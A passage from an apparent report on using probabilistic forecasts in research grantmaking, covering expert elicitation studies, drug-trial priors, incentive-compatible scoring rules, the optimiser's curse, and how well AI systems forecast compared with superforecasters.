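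The later figures for deaths averted are still estimates rather than counts. GiveWell reran its models with newer data, such as costs and the prevalence of vitamin A deficiency. Twelve days after publishing the vaccination review, it found an error in its calculations. Correcting the error raised the estimate of deaths averted by its total funding of $120 million for the programme from about 27,000 to about 45,000. A forecast of the cost per child enrolled would have been easier to resolve. GiveWell had expected about $40, and the actual cost was about $20.

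It can be even harder to know what would have happened without a grant. GiveWell paid for advisers to help Tanzania's government improve treatment of childhood pneumonia. GiveWell reports that the share of health facilities stocking the main medicine rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government was already working towards this. An AI safety funder faces the same problem when a company adopts a method that several research groups were already developing.

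### Researchers judging past AI safety grants

Without a measured outcome, a funder can still ask experts how valuable past grants were. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate how much good each of nine grants had done relative to the others, leaving out anything that would have happened without the money. Most first compared grants in pairs. They then compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with a year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Sempere asked for distributions, which the researchers usually gave as 90% intervals.

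The researchers often contradicted themselves. Five of them used both methods on all nine grants, which gave 45 pairs of intervals. In 19 pairs, the intervals did not overlap.

This shows overconfidence even if the true values are unknown. If two intervals for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong. So at least 19 of the 90 intervals (21%) missed the true value, when only 10% should have. The true figure could be much higher, since two overlapping intervals can both be wrong. The calculation is rough because some researchers gave 80% intervals, and Sempere's instructions didn't make clear whether they should estimate a grant's actual value or its average value across possible outcomes. But any funder can run the same check before any grants have finished by asking experts the same question in two ways, some time apart.

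An earlier experiment produced similar contradictions. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare 15 pieces of research, ranging from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. One researcher valued item M at twice item L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J. These answers imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times.

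The researchers in that experiment agreed fairly well on the order of the 15 items but not on the size of the differences. One thought the best item was about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, while another's answers implied a factor of about four trillion. A funder choosing three of ten projects to fund might need only the order, but it would also need to know how large the differences are to decide how much to spend on each project or whether to save the money for next year.

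Discussion brought the estimates of the AI safety grants closer together. About a month after the first round, five of the researchers talked for an hour, and the sixth read the notes. Each then divided about 100 units of value among the nine grants. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, all six final ranges included the values from 48 to 54. This overlap is only weak evidence of agreement, because one of the ranges ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost any other.

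Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy because social pressure could have produced it. He still considers most of the ranges too narrow. He had also given everyone a briefing that included his own opinions of the grants, which may have pulled their answers in the same direction. He suggests asking a separate group for independent estimates and comparing the two sets.

For important decisions, Sempere recommends writing down the steps by which a grant might do good and estimating each one. He tried this for the Oxford research, which led to the Centre for the Governance of AI. He gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that Google DeepMind would then be the builder. In that case, he supposed, the centre's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from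 50% to 55%. Multiplying these gives

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0016,

or a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere's own figure is half that, which is what one gets by also multiplying by the initial 50%. A reader can find such a slip only because he wrote down the steps. They also show which number matters most. Sempere thought the improvement of five percentage points could reasonably be less than half a point, which would make the whole estimate at least ten times smaller.

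Some steps may be too vague for anyone to estimate. In a discussion of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one participant objected that a "5%" improvement in the US government's competence on AI risk was very badly defined, and that any clarification would probably "wildly swing" the estimates.

There seems to be no published record of an AI safety funder giving quantiles for the results of its grants and later comparing them with what happened. Drug companies have more experience with this kind of forecast.

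### Distributions before drug trials

A drug company deciding whether to pay for a trial is in a similar position to a research funder, except that the trial will later measure the drug's effect. In 2015 and 2016, GSK used the SHELF procedure to obtain experts' distributions for more than 30 studies. The company's investment boards saw these distributions along with the resulting probabilities of success (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017, *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*).

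GSK used to rely on a trial's power, which is the chance of a statistically significant result if the drug has a particular assumed effect. According to *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials*, GSK designed its late-stage trials to have 90% power, but success rates across the industry were lower because drugs often work less well than their developers assume. So the company now calculates a trial's assurance, which averages the power over the experts' whole distribution of possible effects.

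Suppose a trial has 90% power if a drug works as well as its developers hope. Experts give this a 50% chance. They also give a 25% chance that the drug has half the hoped-for effect, which would reduce the power to about 37%, and a 25% chance that it has no effect, in which case the trial would wrongly favour it 2.5% of the time. The assurance is

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.025 = 0.55.

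A board that took the 90% for the chance of success would be far too optimistic.

Research funders should expect two problems that GSK had with its experts. When there was little data, the experts tended to give the effect they wanted rather than the one they expected. Many also belonged to the project team. GSK therefore tries to include some independent experts, has a facilitator question everyone's reasons, and sometimes shows the experts how often similar drugs have succeeded.

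Single-peaked curves caused another problem. Some experts thought a drug might do almost nothing but was very unlikely to do harm. To keep the curve from extending below zero, they shifted the whole distribution towards better results. GSK found that a curve with two peaks, one near zero, often worked better. A two-peaked curve is another way to handle a project that may fail completely, like the sycophancy method with a 30% chance of no effect.

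GSK's procedure can also reveal disagreements among experts and problems with a study's design. When experts disagreed too strongly to settle on one distribution, the board received two or more, with the reasons for each. In a planned study of children, an outside expert pointed out that the drug was unlikely to help the chosen patients. Before giving their estimates, the experts agreed to study a different group.

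Novartis, another drug company, compared its experts' forecasts with trial results in a pilot on the asthma drug fevipiprant. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-hour workshop with five company experts, two of them from the team developing the drug. The final trials were almost complete, but the experts had not seen the results. Novartis had decided to run those trials long before, so the experts could not influence that decision.

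An earlier trial had shown that the drug reduced the number of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' sputum, but no trial had measured its effect on asthma attacks. The facilitator therefore asked about attacks in two steps.

1. The experts assumed that the drug would reduce the cell count by 65%, which was close to the median forecast from the earlier trial. Using SHELF, they agreed on a 30% chance of a reduction in attacks below 25%, a 50% chance of one below 35%, and a 30% chance of one above 40%. The curve fitted to these answers had a median of 33% and a 90% interval from 12% to 56%.

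2. They then gave the median reduction in attacks if the cell count fell by 50%, 60%, 70% or 75% instead. The statisticians used these answers to shift the first curve up or down, and averaged over the likely reductions in the cell count.

Novartis wanted attacks to fall by at least 40%. The experts thought this had only a 30% chance of happening even if the cell count fell by 65%.

The drug also had to improve lung function. To measure how the two outcomes were related, the facilitator asked for the probability that both would fall on the same side of their medians. An answer of 50% would mean the outcomes were unrelated, and 100% would mean they always fell on the same side. This one question lets an analyst avoid treating two related outcomes as independent.

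Holzhauer and colleagues report that the experts' judgements were "well aligned" with the final trial results. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one drug, and many different results would have fallen within a 90% interval as wide as 12% to 56%. The method carries over to AI safety more easily than the result does. An expert on the sycophancy project could first forecast the reduction in a small model, then say what each possible result would imply for a much larger one. The funder could check the first forecast within a year, and would already know how that result should change the expert's view of the larger model.

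## What goes wrong when a forecast decides who gets funded?

Novartis had already committed to its asthma trials when it asked for forecasts, so its experts had no decision to influence. A funder that uses forecasts to choose between proposals gives people reasons to misreport their beliefs. Even if everyone is honest, the proposals with the highest estimates will usually do worse than estimated.

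### Applicants and their friends

Applicants often know more about their project than anyone else, but they also want the money. Suppose an applicant believes their project has a 60% chance of meeting its target, and that saying 80% would raise their chance of getting a $100,000 grant by ten percentage points. If the grant is worth its face value to them, the exaggeration is worth $10,000 on average.

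Few payments for accuracy could outweigh this gain. If the funder pays $1,000 × (1 − squared error), saying 80% instead of 60% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error, which costs the applicant at most $40. The funder would have to raise the $1,000 to at least $250,000, more than the grant itself, to make the loss as large as the gain. Real prizes are also small compared with grants. Optimism, a blockchain organisation, let forecasters choose the recipients of some of its grants in 2025. Each grant was 100,000 of its OP tokens, while the top forecasting prize in Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* was 3,000.

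Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no finite budget can guarantee honesty when experts care about the decision. In their example, a city asks n experts for the probability of a flood and spends ℓ times the average answer on barriers. Even with the best payment scheme, self-interest can distort the spending by roughly

(γ / β) × (ℓ² / n),

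where γ measures the experts' total interest in the decision and β is the budget for paying them. The funder can shrink the distortion by paying more, consulting more experts or making its decision less sensitive to their answers. Halving ℓ cuts it to a quarter. A strict cutoff, where one percentage point can decide whether a project gets everything or nothing, is therefore a bad design. Consulting more experts on the same budget also has a cost, because each of them then has less reason to work hard on the forecast.

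Another approach is to compensate experts for what they lose by forecasting honestly. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely, and a weather forecaster related to the owner of the banquet hall. If an indoor ceremony is worth $200 to the forecaster, the mayor can add $200 to the usual payment for accuracy whenever the forecast keeps the ceremony outdoors. The forecaster then has no reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. But the mayor has to know how much an indoor ceremony is worth to the forecaster, and pay that amount. In grantmaking, this would mean paying rejected applicants about as much as funded ones.

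A field experiment in India shows how much the prospect of a grant can distort forecasts, and when payments help. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses, in groups of about five, to rank themselves and their neighbours on questions including how much each person's profits would rise after a $100 grant. The researchers then gave grants to a random third of the owners. The grants returned about 9.5% a month on average, but 24% to 30% for owners whose neighbours ranked them in the top third. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

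The neighbours clearly knew something useful, but they were less willing to share it when money was at stake. Hussam and colleagues told half of the participants that their answers would affect who received grants. In that half, the correlation between people's reports and the true outcomes was 30% to 34% lower, because they favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. (The researchers measured this on questions about profits, income and assets.)

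Some participants could also earn a payment for truthful answers, worth about $1.70 on average to an honest person. The payment did little to improve people's reports about themselves, but it made their reports about others much more accurate. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* reports an improvement of over 100% when grants were at stake. The payment could be small partly because a ranking only changed someone's chances in a lottery for $100. A reviewer whose close collaborator might win $100,000 would need a much larger payment.

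The best remedy is to get forecasts from reviewers who have no stake in the grant and pay them modestly for accuracy. AI safety is a small field, so many of the best-informed reviewers have worked with the applicants or are competing with them for money. The funder can ask reviewers to declare these conflicts of interest and then exclude their forecasts for the affected projects. Forecasters from outside the field have fewer conflicts but know less about the research.

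Applicants' own forecasts can still be useful if the funder considers their accuracy in later rounds. Suppose a record of exaggeration would reduce an applicant's chance of winning each of the next four $100,000 grants by five percentage points. If the funder noticed, exaggerating would then cost the applicant 4 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $20,000 on average, so a $10,000 gain would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below 50%. One missed target doesn't show that an applicant exaggerated, so the funder should ask for forecasts of several milestones in each application. This won't deter people who don't expect to apply again.

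### When only funded projects have results

Reviewers with no stake in a project can still have a reason to lie if the funder pays them for accuracy. Suppose a reviewer thinks project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. The funder will support the project with the higher forecast and pay the reviewer 1 minus the squared error on that project. If the reviewer is honest, A gets the grant and the expected payment is

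1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76.

If the reviewer says 5% for A and 10% for B, B gets the grant and the expected payment is

1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91.

The reviewer earns more by sending the money to a project that will probably fail, because its result is easier to predict. Paying reviewers this way would push them towards funding projects that are almost certain to succeed or fail, and away from uncertain projects, which may include the most valuable ones.

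The same thing can happen in a market where each forecaster earns money by improving on the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert is honest about solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert thinks is worse, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

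Chen and colleagues show that a funder can remove this incentive by giving every project some chance of funding and dividing the reviewer's score by that chance. Suppose the funder gives the project with the higher forecast a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. An honest reviewer's expected payment is

0.9 × (0.76 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91 / 0.1) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67.

The chances cancel, so the reviewer expects the same payment as if the funder had supported and scored both projects. Saying 5% for A no longer helps, because it lowers the expected score on A from 0.76 to 0.46 and leaves the score on B at 0.91, for a total of 1.37. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more when they are, students have no reason to neglect any.

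Every project needs some chance of being funded, because reviewers have no reason to be accurate about one that will never produce a result. The funder must therefore sometimes fund a worse project. The less often this happens, the larger the payment to reviewers when it does, as the table shows for projects A and B with a basic payment of up to $1,000.

| Chance of funding the lower-rated project | Average chance that the funded project succeeds | Largest possible payment to the reviewer |
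|---|---|---|
| 0% (no guarantee of honesty) | 60% | $1,000 |
| 10% | 55% | $10,000 |
| 1% | 59.5% | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | $1,000,000 |

If the funder scaled everything down so that the largest payment was $1,000, and the lower-rated project had a 1% chance of funding, a perfect forecast for the higher-rated project would earn only about $10. The theory also assumes that reviewers care only about their average payment, but many people would largely ignore a 1% chance of a large sum. A chance of around 10% is more practical, and the funder could also learn from the projects that win by luck whether it has been rejecting good proposals.

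A funder shouldn't give fraudulent or dangerous proposals any chance of funding, and it can remove them before asking for forecasts. If it removed proposals because of low forecasts, reviewers could again eliminate a project whose result was hard to predict.

A funder that doesn't want a lottery can ask one reviewer to recommend a project and pay the reviewer more if it succeeds. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study payments that reward both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast for the recommended option. Suppose the reviewer gives project A a 60% chance of success and project B a 10% chance. If success pays $1,000, the reviewer expects $600 from recommending A and $100 from recommending B. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that the funder can add a bonus for accuracy, as long as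 the bonus is too small to change which recommendation pays best. A bonus of up to $400 would raise the expected totals to $904 for A and $464 for B. However, the funder gets a reliable forecast only for the project it supports, and the bonus has to be tiny if two projects are almost equally good.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes making several experts compete, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. If two reviewers share the same beliefs and one steers the funder from A to B, both can expect to score 0.91 instead of 0.76. The difference between their scores is still zero, so the reviewer gains nothing by steering the funder. This avoids random funding, but the competition has to reward the size of the difference between scores, because a prize for whoever comes first creates a new problem.

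### Prizes for the best forecaster

A single prize is cheap to run and attracts attention, but it can reward forecasters for exaggerating. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so they expect a 20% chance of winning. If the first says 95% instead, they win if the event happens, so they expect an 80% chance.

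Lichtendahl and Winkler, in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), show that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically move their forecast towards 0% or 100%. They point out that this can make calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A funder might then send its reviewers for calibration training, even though the extreme forecasts come from offering a prize for beating other reviewers.

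Some contestants do plan their forecasts this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data science website Kaggle. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Such tactics help more when there are few questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others on five questions. When this forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the best forecast for one question raised this to 16.2%, and changing the stated spread on two questions raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting one of them helped much less. A winner-takes-all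 prize is therefore particularly unsuitable for a grant round with five finished projects.

Monroe and colleagues show that in longer contests, the best forecaster has an incentive to move towards the others' forecasts, because this makes them less likely to lose to a weaker forecaster. The funder would then lose some of the best forecaster's information. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes how forecasters who are behind near the end may instead abandon their real probabilities and gamble on definite predictions. It recommends collecting all forecasts in advance.

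Experiments also show that people take more risk when only the winner gets paid. In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2019), participants could invest in raising the average of an uncertain performance or in widening its spread. With one prize, they invested heavily in spread. A scheme with three levels of prizes gave the organisers better but still imperfect control. Forecasters competing for funding face the same temptation to gamble, though the experiment did not involve forecasting.

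Prizes can also make forecasters keep useful information to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One of the ten said they had commented less because sharing helped their rivals. Withholding information would be especially harmful in a grant review, where the reasons behind a forecast can help the funder as much as the number.

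The simplest remedy is to pay every reviewer according to a proper score. If there can be only one prize, Witkowski and colleagues prove that some randomness is necessary, because no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule always makes honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters has a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

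where scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The others' scores are outside a forecaster's control, so the best strategy is to maximise one's own expected score by being honest. In the example with two forecasters, the one who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.4% chance after saying 95%.

The lottery gives more accurate forecasters only a slight advantage. With ten forecasters, even a perfect one can't have more than a 20% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster will almost certainly win. But this requires the questions to be independent, and the results of AI projects often aren't.

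A funder with a fixed budget can use the formula to divide the money instead of running a lottery. The shares add up to 1, so the total cost is known in advance. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* also pays each forecaster relative to the average of the others. The formula also works for quantiles if the outcome has a known range, because the funder can rescale the quantile scores to run from 0 to 1.

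### The optimiser's curse

Even with honest reviewers, the project with the highest estimate will usually fall short of it. Projects reach the top partly because they are good and partly because someone overestimated them. This is the optimiser's curse, and it closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In such auctions, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

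Suppose a funder receives 20 proposals. Their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reviewers' estimates add independent errors with the same distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64. Only half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between proposals, so the true value of the top-ranked proposal averages half the estimate, or 1.32.

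The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, which statisticians call shrinkage:

adjusted estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m).

Here m is the average true value of such projects, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, the fraction in brackets is 1/2, so the funder should expect 1.32 from a project with an estimate of 2.64. The next table shows how the result depends on the size of the errors.

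| Standard deviation of errors | Average top estimate | Fraction of the estimate to keep | Average true value of the top-ranked project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 80% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 50% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 4.18 | 20% | 0.84 |

As forecast errors grow, the winning project looks better but is actually worse. The overestimate also grows with the number of proposals. For equally good options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average overestimate of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about 2 with 30.

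Shrinkage corrects the funder's expectations, but it doesn't always improve the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the chosen option from choosing the wrong one. In the example, the best of the 20 projects has a true value of 1.87 on average, about 0.55 more than the project the funder picks using noisy estimates. Shrinking all the estimates by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged, so it can't recover this loss, though it can still show that the top project isn't worth its cost.

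When some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinkage can change how projects rank. Suppose one project has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, and another has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5. The adjusted estimates are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the funder should choose the second project.

A perfectly calibrated reviewer would already have made this adjustment. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) confirms in simulations that shrunken estimates remain unbiased after selection if the assumed distribution of true values is correct. Real reviewers are often overconfident, so the funder should use finished projects to estimate how much to shrink their forecasts. If results rise by only half a point for each extra point in the forecast, the funder should move each forecast halfway to the average.

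The formula assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, which may be wrong for research. Suppose 95% of projects are worth 0, 5% are breakthroughs worth 5, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. A project with an estimate of 4 is almost certainly a breakthrough, and its expected value is about 4.9, but the formula gives 2.3. For a project with an estimate of 2, the expected value is about 0.02, but the formula gives 1.2. A funder who expects a few very large successes should use a distribution that includes them, although estimating how common they are will take many past results.

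The curse gets worse when some applicants exaggerate more than others, because the funder then selects for exaggeration as well as for luck. If half of the 20 applicants add 1 to their estimates, an exaggerator will rank first about four times in five, even though the two groups are equally good.

Several of these problems combined in Optimism's grant round. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, forecasters using play money predicted how much the value held in each of 22 projects on its network would grow over 84 days. The five projects with the highest predictions received grants. Their predicted growth totaled $239 million, but a commenter put the actual growth at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, with the highest prediction, $59 million, had no growth by the chosen measure, apparently because of confusion about what the measure counted.

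The optimiser's curse can't explain all of this, because the predictions were too high across all the projects. Optimism suspects that forecasters were trying to influence the grants, that they had no real money to lose by inflating their predictions, and that a starting value of 50 million play tokens anchored their guesses. The forecasts were also a poor guide to the effect of a grant. Forecasters had to predict how much each project would grow "if they receive 100K OP", as quoted in Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, so a project that would have grown anyway could win. A second forecast of growth without the grant would have helped.

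Despite these errors, the forecasters may have chosen reasonably well. Their five projects grew by about $32.5 million more in total than the five that Optimism's grants council ranked highest. Most of the difference came from one project that the council had ranked sixth, so this is weak evidence that forecasters choose better. It does show that forecasts can be far too high and still rank projects usefully.

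### Rewarding a chance of a breakthrough

The forecasters' selections included the two best performers in the comparison and the worst. A funder looking for breakthroughs might welcome that risk and favour proposals with a high 95% quantile. But this gives applicants and sympathetic reviewers a reason to inflate the upper ends of their intervals, and ordinary scoring does little to discourage this.

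The expert whose 5% and 95% quantiles for the sycophancy project are 0 and 60, with the straight-line curve from −20 to 100, expects an interval score of 90 from an honest answer. Lower scores are better. An overconfident answer that reports 30 as the 95% quantile has an expected score of 180, while a hyped answer that reports 90 has an expected score of 101. Both answers are wrong by 30 points, but hype worsens the expected score by only about an eighth as much as overconfidence does.

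Hype is also difficult to detect. If a reviewer inflates their 95% quantiles, almost no results will exceed them, but a calibrated reviewer also has a 36% chance of seeing no results above theirs in 20 independent projects. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until there are 59 projects. A funder who warns reviewers about overconfidence and then rewards high upper quantiles may therefore get wide intervals that are no better informed than the narrow ones they replaced.

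Even an honest wide interval may reflect the reviewer's knowledge more than the project. The archivist gives every project a 95% quantile of 60, while a specialist who has studied the method might give 18. A funder that chooses by the upper quantile will favour the projects its reviewers understand least, which are also the ones whose estimates it should shrink most.

The funder should instead ask reviewers directly for the probability of a breakthrough, such as a reduction above 60%. It can then compare their answers with how often past projects achieved this, and check them against results across all its grants. If reviewers give each of 50 funded projects a 10% chance, about five should be breakthroughs, and if the projects are independent, the chance of seeing none is only 0.5%. The funder should also ask what would have to be true for a project to succeed on that scale. If a cheap experiment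 could settle that question, a small grant to run it could show whether the project has a real chance of a breakthrough or the forecast was just vague.

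## Can AI systems supply the distributions?

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). An AI system can answer the same questions for far less money, and it has no colleagues among the applicants who might bias its forecasts. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on general questions about world events, but there is much less evidence that they can give calibrated quantiles for the result of a particular safety project.

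### Accuracy on general questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems for the probabilities of future events. Some questions come automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

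The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports other objections from superforecasters on the LEAP panel. They say that many of the questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that with so many AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection about luck is another case of the optimiser's curse.

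A more serious problem for a funder is that it has no market price to give a model for a proposal that only the applicants and reviewers have read. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on questions from prediction platforms, and *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it.

Metaculus avoids the outdated human baseline by giving people and bots the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. On a yes-or-no question, a point means giving about 1% more probability to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, or about 22% more probability. The summer result is close to a tie, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a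 margin of error of about six points either way. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Bots have also done well in an open contest. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, with two more in the top five. Those were interim standings, and luck strongly affects who leads a single contest, so Metaculus's comparison of teams is better evidence.

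None of this shows that AI systems are good at forecasting AI. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A funder therefore can't rely on AI systems to correct people's underestimates of AI progress.

### From probabilities to quantiles

ForecastBench has tested probabilities of events, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026. Good results on yes-or-no questions don't guarantee good quantiles. The intelligence analysts described earlier, for example, were underconfident on questions with two possible answers but overconfident when they gave intervals.

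Metaculus's comparisons include some numeric questions, for which each forecaster gives a whole distribution. Metaculus combines each team's distributions with a linear pool. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 of these questions, after losing by 23.2 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples. The average score also doesn't show how often the bots' 90% intervals contained the correct answer.

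Until better evidence exists, a funder could build a distribution from yes-or-no questions, where AI systems have a longer record. For the sycophancy project, it could ask a model for the chance that the reduction exceeds 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, each in a separate session. The answers would give points on the cumulative curve. The funder could also spot some inconsistencies. If the model gives a 25% chance to a reduction above 30% and a 28% chance to one above 40%, at least one answer must be wrong. Few experts would answer twenty such questions about every proposal, but a model can do so cheaply.

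Combining several models helps only if the models are good. In the spring comparison, the top bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about two points below them. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. This supports the earlier suggestion to drop the worst forecasters and weight the rest equally, at least when forecasters differ in skill as much as these bots did.

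### Conditional and causal forecasts

A grant forecast is conditional, because it concerns what will happen if the funder makes the grant. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. Several companies now offer conditional forecasts, but the experts Alexander consulted thought that AI systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters. These experts expected gradual improvement and were working on a new test.

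Even perfect conditional forecasts can mislead a funder about the effect of its funding. Suppose half of the applicants are strong teams and half are weak. The forecaster can't tell them apart, but the funder has interviewed everyone and usually can.

| | Strong team | Weak team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving the grant | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of success with the grant | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of success without the grant | 60% | 10% |

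The grant raises any team's chance of success by 20 percentage points. But 80% of the funded teams are strong, compared with 20% of the rejected ones, so the correct conditional forecasts are

if funded: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

if rejected: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

The two forecasts differ by 50 points, but the grant's real effect is 20. The other 30 come from what we can infer about the team from the funder's decision. Both forecasts are calibrated, so checking them against results would never expose the mistake of attributing all 50 points to the grant. A causal forecast removes the extra 30 by comparing the same team with and without the money.

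The experts Alexander consulted suggest building causal forecasts from many conditional ones. In the example, the forecaster would answer separately for strong and weak teams and find an effect of 20 points for each. Ten yes-or-no factors would require forecasts for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works.

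For the method to work, the forecaster has to include every important factor that affects both the funder's decision and the project's result, but leave out consequences of the grant. If the grant lets a team hire an engineer, comparing only teams that have an engineer would hide part of the benefit. Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a mathematical framework for predicting the effects of interventions, gives rules for choosing the factors. But Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to supply calibrated numbers for causal models. If a funder chooses between proposals by lottery, the forecaster doesn't need to choose factors, because a random draw contains no information about the team.

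Causal forecasts are also hard to check, since nobody can observe the same project both with and without its grant. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on as many times as they like, which shows them both the effect of the change and the distribution of outcomes. A real project gives only one result, but with 200 replays researchers could check a single forecast's quantiles, since about 10 replays should end below a calibrated 5% quantile.

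Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but doubts that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting would be very different in the two settings. They might be, because a game has fixed rules and a complete record of each position, whereas a funder may not be able to explain why it preferred one team to another. The experiment should at least show whether AI systems can tell a conditional question from a causal one.

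### Judging research

Forecasting a project's result also takes some ability to judge the research idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI-written proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers shared the work of scoring the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had reported strong confidence and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

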